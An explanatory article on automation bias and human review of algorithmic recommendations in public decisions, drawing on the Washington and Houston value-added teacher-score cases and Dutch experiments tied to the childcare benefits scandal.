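# When AI recommendations shape public decisions in education and management

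## How an AI recommendation can change an official's decision

Schools, universities and government agencies increasingly use software that produces a mark, ranking, alert or risk score (an estimate of how likely a person is to drop out or commit fraud, for example), but leave the formal decision to a member of staff. The software's output is called an AI recommendation. The staff member can depart from it, which is called an override. Older statistical scores have long been used in the same way, such as in bail hearings, and much of the evidence comes from them.

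Suppose a teacher would give a pupil's essay 8 out of 10 without help, but gives it 7 when an AI's mark of 6 appears beside it. Nobody ordered the change, and the school's records will show only the teacher's mark.

Some teachers already work in roughly this way. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot in the Puget Sound region of the United States, where teachers valued the AI's written feedback even when they doubted its scores, and did not treat its output as final. The teachers were volunteers, and much of the data was self-reported. Even if the finding is accurate, it does not show how much the AI's scores influenced the teachers' marks, because a teacher who changes the AI's 6 to a 7 has not treated the 6 as final but may still have been influenced by it.

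### Why the mark moves

Perhaps the AI identified a weakness that the teacher had missed and 7 is a better mark than 8, in which case the teacher followed good advice and the change is not a bias. The change may instead be due to anchoring, in which a person's judgment stays close to the first figure they see, whoever supplied it. A colleague's 6 pencilled in the margin would then have had the same effect. Automation bias is more specific and means following an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any, as when the teacher skims the essay because the marking seems already done.

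The teacher may also have been quite sure of the 8 and still avoided it. In McLaughlin and Spiess's (2022) model of joint decisions by people and algorithms, a decision-maker can treat a recommendation as the default and be reluctant to deviate from it. Bail judges seem to behave this way. Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithmic recommendation, and found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this as a result of judges bearing less of the blame for a mistake when they have a recommendation.

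Teachers may also be influenced by what they already think of a pupil. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. For example, a teacher accepts the 6 without checking it when the pupil has a weak reputation, but looks again when the pupil has a strong one. Some people also show algorithm aversion, which means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. The best-known evidence for this is narrower than its reputation suggests. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that in the influential 2015 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people turned away from an algorithm after they had watched it err. Participants who had not seen it err chose it more often than their own judgment.

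Officials can make two kinds of mistakes with AI recommendations, and the same official can make both. Over-reliance is accepting recommendations that are wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting ones that are right.

### Two tests for automation bias

Researchers look for automation bias with two different comparisons, and findings that seem to clash may simply come from different ones.

The no-advice test measures whether people do worse with wrong machine advice than with no advice. One group sees the essay with a wrong mark, another sees the essay alone, and the advice caused any extra errors in the first group. The same-advice test measures whether people follow a machine more than they follow a human who gives identical advice. Both groups see the same mark of 6, but one group hears that an AI produced it and the other that an examiner did.

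In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) argue that studies should compare algorithmic advice with the same advice from a person. If the comparison group gets no advice, researchers cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of any professional advice that includes a number. They add that participants need to see evidence that contradicts the advice, because otherwise following it may be reasonable. Their experiments, on Dutch school boards deciding which teacher to let go, met both conditions.

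The same-advice test, which compares how officials respond to identical advice from an AI and from a person, is the right test for isolating what is special about machines. But a null result shows only that officials treat both sources alike, not that they resist wrong recommendations. A pupil with a wrong mark is no better off because the teacher would have trusted a human examiner just as much. The no-advice test, which compares decisions made with and without a recommendation, is therefore more informative about harm. The same-advice test is more useful for choosing a remedy. If a suggested mark from any source would have swayed the teacher, a warning about machines in particular is probably misdirected.

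The same-advice test can also come out positive when nobody suffers. In one of their experiments, Logg and colleagues had 202 people guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the advice "163 pounds", and let them guess again. They measured the weight each person put on the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

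A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The teacher who moves from 8 to 7 after seeing a 6 scores 0.5. People who believed the figure came from an algorithm averaged 0.45, and those who believed it came from other participants averaged 0.30. The true weight was 164 pounds, so those who relied more on the algorithm were right to do so. In another experiment, professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

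### From cockpits to public offices

The study of automation bias began in aviation. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested working pilots in airline-style cockpits. They defined automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, where people follow a wrong instruction from the system.

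*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five laboratory studies, compares people working with and without automated advice. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average. Despite causing these errors, the aid improved overall performance. Students with it gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

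The students did not think the aid was infallible either. They estimated its reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94% for both announcements and instructions. In a later study, Skitka described a conflict between a computer and a set of gauges, stated how reliable each was, and asked 70 students which they would obey. They mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the flying task had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than weighed and dismissed them. If the same is true of officials, the danger is less that they respect computers too much than that they read a file less carefully once it comes with a recommendation. How far the finding applies to officials is uncertain, because an essay or a benefit claim has no gauge that is always right.

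*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) notes that evidence from public administration came late. A more general assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how far people have to account for their decisions. In a randomised experiment cited in the report, 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The effort finding matters for public offices, where accepting a recommendation often takes one click and overriding it may require a written justification.

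An AI's particular score need not determine the decision when experts have time and a full file. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to over 70% of applicants, but a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Because every officer saw a score, the experiment did not test whether the presence of a score changed how officers read the files.

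### When human review adds errors

Both tests take the unaided or human-advised person as the baseline. An agency that already has a system must also choose whether to act on its output directly or use human review, in which a person checks each recommendation first and can override it. The gap between the person's performance without the system and the system's performance alone can be large. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports experiments by Green and Chen in which people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

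Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them, catches 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly overrides 3% of the right ones. The reviewer therefore misses 30 wrong recommendations and overrides an average of 28.5 of the 950 right ones. The total is 58.5 errors, more than the 50 there would have been without review.

In general, let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and $w$ the share of right ones that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then

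$$\text{final error rate} = e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

and review reduces errors only if

$$e > \frac{w}{c+w}$$

This reviewer breaks even when the system's error rate is 0.03/0.43, or about 7%. The reviewer improves decisions if the system errs more often than that, and otherwise makes them worse.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors after review |
|---|---|
| 20 | 41.4 |
| 50 | 58.5 |
| 70 | 69.9 |
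| 100 | 87 |
| 200 | 144 |

If the system's error rate is 5%, the reviewer reduces errors overall only by catching more than 57% of the wrong recommendations or overriding fewer than about 2.1% of the correct ones. Assuming a catch rate of 40% is fair, since Skitka's students resisted about 35% of the wrong instructions even though they had accurate instruments to check.

The calculation assumes yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer. With marks on a scale, an override can replace one wrong mark with another. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. The reviewer removes 20 errors and adds 28.5, so review still reduces total harm if the average error removed is more than about 1.4 times as serious as the average error added. That could easily be true where the reviewer mostly clears innocent people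 of fraud and occasionally lets a real fraudster go. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly requires a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", so having a reviewer is not enough to meet either standard.

The two rates also tend to move together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats review as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. On that view, telling reviewers to be more suspicious will usually raise both $c$ and $w$, and only a better ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones raises $c$ without raising $w$. The catch rate also changes when the system does. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026)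 found that even untrained people significantly reduced the false positives, or incorrect matches, of face recognition software. But stricter settings, which produced fewer false matches, left ones that were harder for people to spot.

Officials can be poor at choosing when to override a recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in an American city who could overrule a risk algorithm. According to a 2024 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and most made overrides no better than random. In the formula, random overriding means $c = w$, so it helps only when the system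 is wrong more than half the time. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They appeared to use relevant facts that it lacked, such as a defendant's drug problem, which is the strongest argument for keeping a person in the process.

### What the affected person can claim

An official's obligations to the pupil depend on more than error counts. Anyone subject to a public decision can reasonably make five claims on the body that makes it, and these claims can be used to assess systems as different as automated essay marking and fraud scoring. Laws on human oversight turn parts of these claims into legal duties, using their own definitions.

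The first requirement is that the final decision, after any review, be accurate. A system's good average performance does not justify giving the wrong grade to a pupil whose essay deserved an 8.

The second claim is to equal treatment. Selective adherence can lead to unequal treatment even when the scores are fair, because officials apply the same score differently to different people. The scores themselves can also lead to unequal treatment. If the admissions officers had followed the models closely, an applicant's place could have depended on which of the two equally good models the university happened to install.

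A person affected by a decision can also demand reasons that relate to their case. For example, a pupil who is told only that "the system gave it a 6" learns nothing about the essay.

The fourth is a decision-maker who answers for the result. Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that an official can be formally responsible for a decision but still defer to the machine. Albright's study of judges suggests that deferring might suit officials partly because some of the blame falls on the recommendation.

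The last claim concerns contestability, the practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and get it corrected. A pupil who never learns that the teacher saw an AI-recommended 6 cannot argue that it lowered the mark.

People can make similar claims on a bank or a private employer, but those claims carry more weight against a public body that people cannot leave. A customer who distrusts a bank's scoring can try another bank, but a benefit claimant has no second welfare office, and a child of school age must attend school. Because people cannot leave an agency that treats them badly, they depend on being given reasons and being able to appeal for protection. The difference is one of degree, since a rejected university applicant can apply elsewhere and some private services are very hard to avoid. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add that governments use these systems in areas with especially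 large consequences for people's lives.

Ruschemeier (2023) describes a "leverage effect" in education and benefits administration, where wide use of decision-support systems increases the number of people automation bias can affect. If a system marks a certain kind of essay too low, it does so in every school that uses it, whereas a harsh teacher affects one class. A pupil who changes schools may therefore get the same low mark again.

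## Teachers dismissed on a statistical score in Washington and Houston

In the early 2010s, many American teachers were scored by a statistical model, and their employers used the scores to help decide whether they kept their jobs. Between 2010 and 2015, a number of states passed laws requiring teacher evaluations to include objective measures such as pupils' test results, according to Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. Washington, DC, and Houston both used a value-added score, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress.

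### How the score works

The model first predicts the test result each pupil would have obtained with an average teacher. Isenberg and Hock (2012), in *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added in DC, 2011-2012 School Year*, describe the version that the research firm Mathematica ran for Washington. It based the prediction on the pupil's mathematics and reading results from the year before, and on factors such as poverty, limited English, learning disabilities and past attendance. The teacher's score is roughly the average gap between actual and predicted results across the class:

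$$\text{value added} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{actual}_i - \text{predicted}_i)$$

Take an invented class of five:

| Pupil | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 55 | +3 |
| B | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| C | 47 | 51 | +4 |
| D | 71 | 73 | +2 |
| E | 55 | 43 | −12 |

The differences add up to −5, so the teacher's score is −1, slightly below average. If illness on the day of the test kept pupil E from scoring the predicted 55, the same teaching would have produced a score of +1.4 had E been well.

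Luck averages out as classes get larger, but slowly. Suppose chance moves each pupil's result with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 10 points. The average over 25 pupils then has a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2 points, from chance alone, and an exactly average teacher scores −2 or lower about one year in six. In 2011–12 the standard deviation of Washington teachers' scores, before a final adjustment, was 4.0 points in mathematics and 2.7 in reading, on a test scale of 0 to 99. Chance variation of that size would account for a quarter of the variance in the mathematics scores and 55% in reading.

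As a precaution, Mathematica reported no score for teachers with fewer than 15 pupils and moved scores based on few pupils towards the average. Even so, *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance* puts the likely error rate for comparing a teacher with the average at about 35% with one year of data, the amount Washington used, and 25% with three. The National Research Council (2015), in *Improving Teacher Quality*, notes that using more years would make the scores more stable but would also mean judging teachers partly on old performance.

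### Sarah Wysocki's dismissal

Washington introduced its evaluation system, IMPACT, in 2009. In 2010–11, teachers who had a value-added score were rated 50% on that score, 35% on classroom observations, 10% on the principal's rating of their contribution to the school, and 5% on a value-added score for the whole school. A teacher who lost one point on individual value added therefore needed more than 1.4 extra points on observations to make up for it. Teachers rated "ineffective" once, or "minimally effective" two years in a row, were subject to dismissal.

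Sarah Wysocki had taught at MacFarland Middle School for two years. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who spoke to Wysocki for the book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, says the principal and parents gave her excellent reviews. One evaluation called Wysocki "one of the best teachers I've ever come into contact with". The district dismissed her at the end of the 2010–11 school year because a very low value-added score outweighed those reviews.

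Wysocki suspected that someone had inflated her pupils' earlier results. *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense* (Loewus, 2012) reports that more than half of her class had come from an elementary school under investigation for an unusually high number of erasures on its tests. Wysocki said that some pupils who had scored "advanced" the year before arrived with no reading skills. O'Neil adds that 29% of the school's pupils ranked as advanced readers, five times the district average.

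Inflated earlier results can distort a teacher's score more than ordinary luck, because they push many predictions in the same direction and so do not average out. In the 2011–12 model described by Isenberg and Hock, which was substantially the same as the previous year's, an extra 10 points on last year's reading test raised a pupil's predicted reading result by about 6 points. If 13 pupils in a class of 25 arrived with scores inflated by 10 points, their teacher's score would fall by roughly 3 points, which is more than the standard deviation of reading scores across the city's teachers. No one has proved that Wysocki's pupils arrived with inflated scores, but fairly modest cheating would have been enough to make an average teacher look weak.

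Wysocki appealed and lost. Jason Kamras, the official who created IMPACT, called such a gap between observations and score "quite rare" and stood by the result. He later told the *Washington Post* that the erasures were "suggestive" but the evidence was not conclusive. O'Neil objects that districts hold teachers to a far higher standard of evidence than they do the models used to judge them. That seems right, since a single year's score is also only suggestive. But O'Neil also counts all 206 teachers dismissed that year as having failed under the value-added model. By Loewus's count, only 12% of Washington's teachers received value-added scores, so many of the 206 probably lost their jobs because of other ratings.

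A score can also be wrong because someone made a mistake in the calculation. *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reports that Mathematica miscalculated the 2012–13 scores of about 10% of the 440 Washington teachers who had them. The mistakes gave 22 teachers ratings that were too low and 22 ratings that were too high. The district fired one teacher as a result and later tried to reinstate that person. A teacher is unlikely to find such a mistake without access to the data and the calculation, and this lack of access became the subject of a lawsuit in Houston.

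### The Houston ruling

The Houston Independent School District licensed its value-added model from the software company SAS. The model compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone is likely to move it. Teachers who scored below −2 on this index fell into the lowest of five bands. In a class of 25 with a standard error of 2 points, as in the example above, that means more than 4 points below average. If the standard error captured all the luck involved, only about 2% of exactly average teachers would fall that low by chance. The cut-off therefore gave teachers some protection against noise, but none against a data-entry mistake or a bug.

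Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. The district asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. In May 2017, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas denied the request on one claim and granted it on three (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017).

The successful claim was about procedure. The US Constitution bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law, and most of the union's teachers had a protected property interest in keeping their jobs. Earlier rulings required a district to tell a teacher facing dismissal the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. Houston gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report, and a list of the pupils linked to them, with the share of each pupil's instruction they had provided. Teachers could not see the equations, the source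 code or the full set of test scores. SAS treated the code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which did not audit the scores it received. The teachers' expert witness had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores.

The district also would not promptly correct a mistake once someone found it. It told teachers that changing one person's information meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. The judge called this a "house-of-cards fragility". Because each score depended on all the others, a teacher would need the data behind every score to verify a single one.

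The judge relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the controllers could not have the samples retested, even though they knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director. Houston's teachers likewise had a general account of the method but could not check their own results. The district argued that due process could not force SAS to reveal its secrets. The judge agreed, but concluded that the remedy was to overturn the policy without requiring SAS to disclose them.

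The teachers' other claims failed:

- They argued that the scores were too unreliable to have any rational connection with employing good teachers. The constitutional test is very lenient, and the judge held that governments may use "blunt tools".
- They called the system too vague to tell them how to avoid dismissal. The judge answered that a standard can be clear enough even if it is unfair or prone to error.
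- They claimed unequal treatment, because the district allegedly made supervisors align classroom ratings with the scores. The judge did not regard this practice as a way of classifying teachers, which an equal protection claim requires.

The constitutional problem was thus that teachers could not check the scores, whatever their quality. The ruling was also provisional, because at that stage a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side resisting summary judgment, and the remaining claim never reached trial. The district settled in October 2017, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal, Loewus reports. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The national union's account, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, describes the ban as lasting as long as a teacher cannot independently test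 or challenge the score, which would still allow a score that teachers could check.

### Error, deference and secrecy

In these cases, the scores contained error, managers or their rules gave the scores too much weight, and teachers could not effectively contest them. Fixing one of these problems would not have fixed the others. For instance, publishing SAS's code would have helped teachers find a bug, but a correctly calculated score can still mostly reflect luck. The judge made the same distinction, using "accuracy" to mean only that the vendor had applied its own method correctly to the right data.

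Deference took a different form in each city. In Washington the principal, who knew Wysocki's work, did not defer to the score and later vouched for her to other schools. But IMPACT's formula had already fixed how little a principal's opinion could count, which largely removed the freedom to override the score, so this is not quite automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based their experiment's scenario on Wysocki's case but let participants override the score.

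Houston's managers had more discretion but were under pressure about how to use it. In 2012 the district made low value-added results a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals on whether the district met that goal. The district told the court that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The judge replied that it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the score. Many cases never reached a hearing. The union identified 12 members who had lost their contracts over low scores, and all of them resigned, retired or moved to another post without termination proceedings.

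The district denied an allegation that classroom ratings were aligned with the statistical score. If they were, this made matters worse, because a supervisor who adjusts a rating to match the score no longer provides a second opinion, and the score's real weight rises above the 50% it officially had from 2012 to 2014. Still, Houston often did not act on the score, and most teachers with very low scores kept their jobs. In each of the three years to 2014, between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left, while the goal implied at least 85%.

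### The case for value-added scores

The scores do carry information about teaching. In a Los Angeles experiment cited by Isenberg and Hock, Kane and Staiger took pairs of teachers with different value-added scores and had classes randomly assigned to them the following year. The earlier gap in scores predicted the later gap in pupils' results, so it did not just reflect which pupils each teacher usually got. The principals had volunteered, and their schools may not be typical. Chetty and colleagues found that when teachers moved to another school, their value added persisted, which also suggests it reflects the teacher. Even one of the Houston teachers' experts agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results.

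Relying on administrators' judgement has weaknesses too. Their classroom observations typically involve one observer and one or two visits, the National Research Council points out, and before these reforms teachers rarely received a rating other than satisfactory or excellent. In 2012–13, Washington's administrators gave only 12 of 3,294 teachers less than 2 out of 4 for their contribution to the school. A district that relied on such ratings would struggle to identify bad teachers, and their pupils would suffer. But Washington had a better option than a single principal's opinion, because it also sent trained outside teachers to observe lessons, and its guidelines called for five observations a year for most teachers.

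The Council's experts disagreed about whether to use value-added scores in evaluation. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, accepted test scores as one piece of evidence but called a weight of 50% unwise. The error rates support that position. A score that is informative across hundreds of teachers can be badly wrong about one of them, so a low score is a good reason to observe a teacher more closely, but not to dismiss one whose observations are excellent.

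The Houston settlement bound only one district, and federal courts had already rejected challenges to value-added scores in Florida and Tennessee, though on different grounds. The AFT credits the Every Student Succeeds Act, the law that replaced No Child Left Behind, with ending the federal emphasis on test scores. Community Impact's *Harris County judge issues temporary order halting Houston ISD evaluation system* (2023) reports that Houston's teachers went back to court in 2023 over a new evaluation system, and that a judge temporarily halted it. The teachers complained, among other things, that the district had not made its criteria clear. In 2025 and 2026, the role of value-added scores in a teacher's evaluation still depends on the state and district. A public employer that dismisses teachers on a vendor's secret calculation could still face the due process claim that Houston settled.

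## Dutch school boards and civil servants deciding which teacher to dismiss

In three Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recorded how many of 2,854 participants overruled a teacher's low score. Unlike Sarah Wysocki's principal, the participants were free to do so.

### The three experiments

Each participant acted as a member of a school board that had to end the contract of one of three teachers. The board had a written evaluation and a score for each teacher, and participants were told the scores were 95% accurate. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score was never the one with the worst written evaluation, so participants who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher were following the score despite contrary evidence.

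In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% followed the algorithm and 11.9% followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the comparison with 904 more people, which brought the combined figures to 11.1% for the algorithm and 10.5% for the consultants. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.5 percentage points less deference to the algorithm to 3.7 points more. It is therefore unlikely that people defer much more to the algorithm than to consultants, though the experiments could easily have missed a small difference. PsyPost reported a contrasting result for marks from a similar comparison with over 1,300 teachers in Greece.

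The second experiment also varied the name of the lowest-scoring teacher, to test for selective adherence. Participants followed the low score in 12.3% of cases when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name and in 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch name, an odds ratio of about 1.5. This gap did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the consultants, so there is no evidence that advice from an algorithm brings out the stereotype more than advice from consultants does.

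Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants for the third experiment, and the results changed. The civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants, with an odds ratio of 0.54. At that ratio, if 10% had followed the consultants, about 5.7% would have followed the algorithm. The ethnic pattern from the second experiment did not recur.

### The childcare benefits scandal

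Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a political scandal explains the change. Shortly before the third experiment, it emerged that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded the money back.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes the risk classification model that the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Nationality was one of the risk factors. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being told the reasons for the scores. The authority had not assessed the model's human rights risks before using it, and parents who tried to challenge a decision faced long and opaque procedures.

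The authority should have deleted its records of people's second nationality in 2014. In May 2018 it still held them for over 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The Dutch data protection regulator called this processing "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". The regulator later fined the authority €2.7 million for keeping the records and using them to decide which families to investigate, as Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports. By then the government had resigned over the affair.

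Nationality also counted outside the model. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that, in a related case about a list of suspected fraudsters, an internal investigation found that tax staff had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk. Human review offers little protection in such an office, because a reviewer who already associates foreign parents with fraud will find the model's scores convincing where they are most likely to be unfair. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore regard the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence.

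The Netherlands is still dealing with the consequences of the benefits scandal. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). The finance ministry also compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to sources and internal documents cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

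### Did the scandal change the answers?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. This would explain both changes, since alert officials would trust the algorithm less and take more care with a Moroccan-Dutch teacher. The lower trust also fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people trust an algorithm less after seeing it err, as Dutch officials had just done on the national news.

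But the experiments did not test this interpretation. The third experiment took place at a different time from the others, and its participants were civil servants instead of members of the public. To separate the effects of timing and participants, researchers would have needed to test civil servants before the scandal or members of the public after it. Dutch civil servants may always have been more careful about ethnicity than the average citizen. They may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, because newspapers were covering algorithmic discrimination heavily at the time, and given the answer they thought was expected of a public servant.

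Chance could also explain why the ethnic pattern did not appear among civil servants. By a rough calculation, an experiment with 1,345 people would miss a real difference as large as the one in the second experiment about three times in ten, so the pattern's absence is weak evidence that anything had changed.

The scandal may have made officials more careful, but it did not fix the systems they worked with. According to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the data protection regulator wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" and that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms. Student finance checks became another Dutch example of such algorithms.

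### The evidence for selective adherence

The ethnic difference in the second experiment is statistically fragile. If half of the 904 participants saw each kind of name, about 56 people followed the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name and 39 when the name was Dutch, a difference of about 17 people. If names made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance 8.3% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The result is significant (p = .04) only in a one-sided test, which ignores gaps in the unexpected direction. That test is defensible because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's theory predicted the direction, but a result that depends on it needs a replication, which the third experiment did not provide.

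The experiment would count a prejudiced participant as following the advice even if that person would have dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher without seeing any score. Ordinary discrimination could thus produce the same gap as selective adherence. Distinguishing the two would require a comparison group that saw the names and evaluations without scores. The distinction matters for the remedy, because removing the score would not help against ordinary discrimination.

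VU Amsterdam's summary of the research, *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?*, mentions three experiments and reports evidence of selective adherence, but omits that the civil servants did not show it. OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, a chapter on behavioural public administration, says more cautiously that civil servants "may" develop selective adherence.

A study of Dutch police officers provides some support for the broader idea that people favour advice that fits what they already believe. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 officers to help fence off the area around a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, a mock AI system recommended one of two locations for catching the fleeing suspects. Interviews with other officers had established which location fitted professional judgement. After a cash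 machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to drive off by motorway, so the location near the motorway fitted.

The officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. They rated advice that fitted professional judgement about 0.4 points higher than advice that did not. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. A short explanation of the recommendation made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing view, and that they "only trust" AI advice that confirms what they already thought.

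That conclusion is too strong. Average trust in advice that went against professional judgement was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, both above the middle of the scale. Trusting such advice less is also not clearly a bias. If robbers tend to flee by motorway, an officer has good reason to doubt advice to look elsewhere. The experiment did not define either location as correct, so it cannot show whether the officers' instincts improved their decisions. It also involved no ethnic stereotype. Still, Selten and colleagues reasonably take it as a warning that officers will probably not correct a system's errors when they share its biases.

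Evidence from real decisions is mixed. *Man and machine* cites Stevenson and Doleac's (2024) study of sentencing, in which a defendant's race was one of the factors that predicted when judges departed from algorithmic advice. Selective adherence would produce that pattern, but so would differences between cases that judges could see and the researchers could not. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found no evidence that giving child-protection supervisors a risk score widened racial disparities. These studies do not establish that officials generally adhere selectively, but they make it a plausible risk that an agency should check for by comparing override rates between groups in its own records.

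### Was it right to ignore the score?

Nearly 90% of participants in the first two experiments rejected the score's recommendation of which teacher to dismiss. They had been told in the instructions that the score was 95% accurate. If it was, many of them may have relied on it too little.

Suppose one of the three teachers really is the weakest, and the score identifies that teacher 95% of the time. Suppose also that the written evaluation does so 80% of the time, that the two make their mistakes independently, and that a mistake is equally likely to land on either of the other teachers. The score then picks each wrong teacher 2.5% of the time, and the evaluation picks each wrong teacher 10% of the time. When the score and the evaluation point to different teachers, the probability that the score is right is

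$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.025 \times 0.80 + 0.025 \times 0.10} \approx 0.81$$

The written evaluation is right in only 17% of these disagreements, and in another 2% the weakest teacher is the third teacher. A board that wanted to dismiss the weakest teacher should therefore follow the score, unless it thought the evaluation was at least as accurate as the score.

Participants may not have believed that the score was right 95% of the time, and the accuracy of real scores gives them good reason to doubt it. A value-added score based on one year of data is right roughly 65% of the time. If the score in the example were that accurate, it would be right in 29% of disagreements and the evaluation in 63%, so the board should override the score. A board may also have reasons to keep a teacher other than predicted performance. Whether the participants were too sceptical depends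 on what they thought the score measured and how far they believed the claim about its accuracy, which cannot be determined from their choices.

Other research suggests that under-reliance is common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. Although the cadets were misled less often, they were not similarly more willing to accept correct advice. An agency that trains staff only to distrust a system may likewise find that they follow less incorrect advice without accepting much more correct advice.

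### What a school board on paper leaves out

The Dutch experiments had no group that decided without a score, so they cannot show that the score had no influence. If 4% of participants would have dismissed the same teacher on the written evaluations alone, the score would have changed about 7 decisions in 100, whoever produced it. In each of those cases, a teacher would have lost a job to a colleague with a worse evaluation. If 11% would have chosen that teacher anyway, the score would have changed nothing overall. The police study also lacked this comparison, because Selten and colleagues excluded from their analysis a group that received no AI recommendation.

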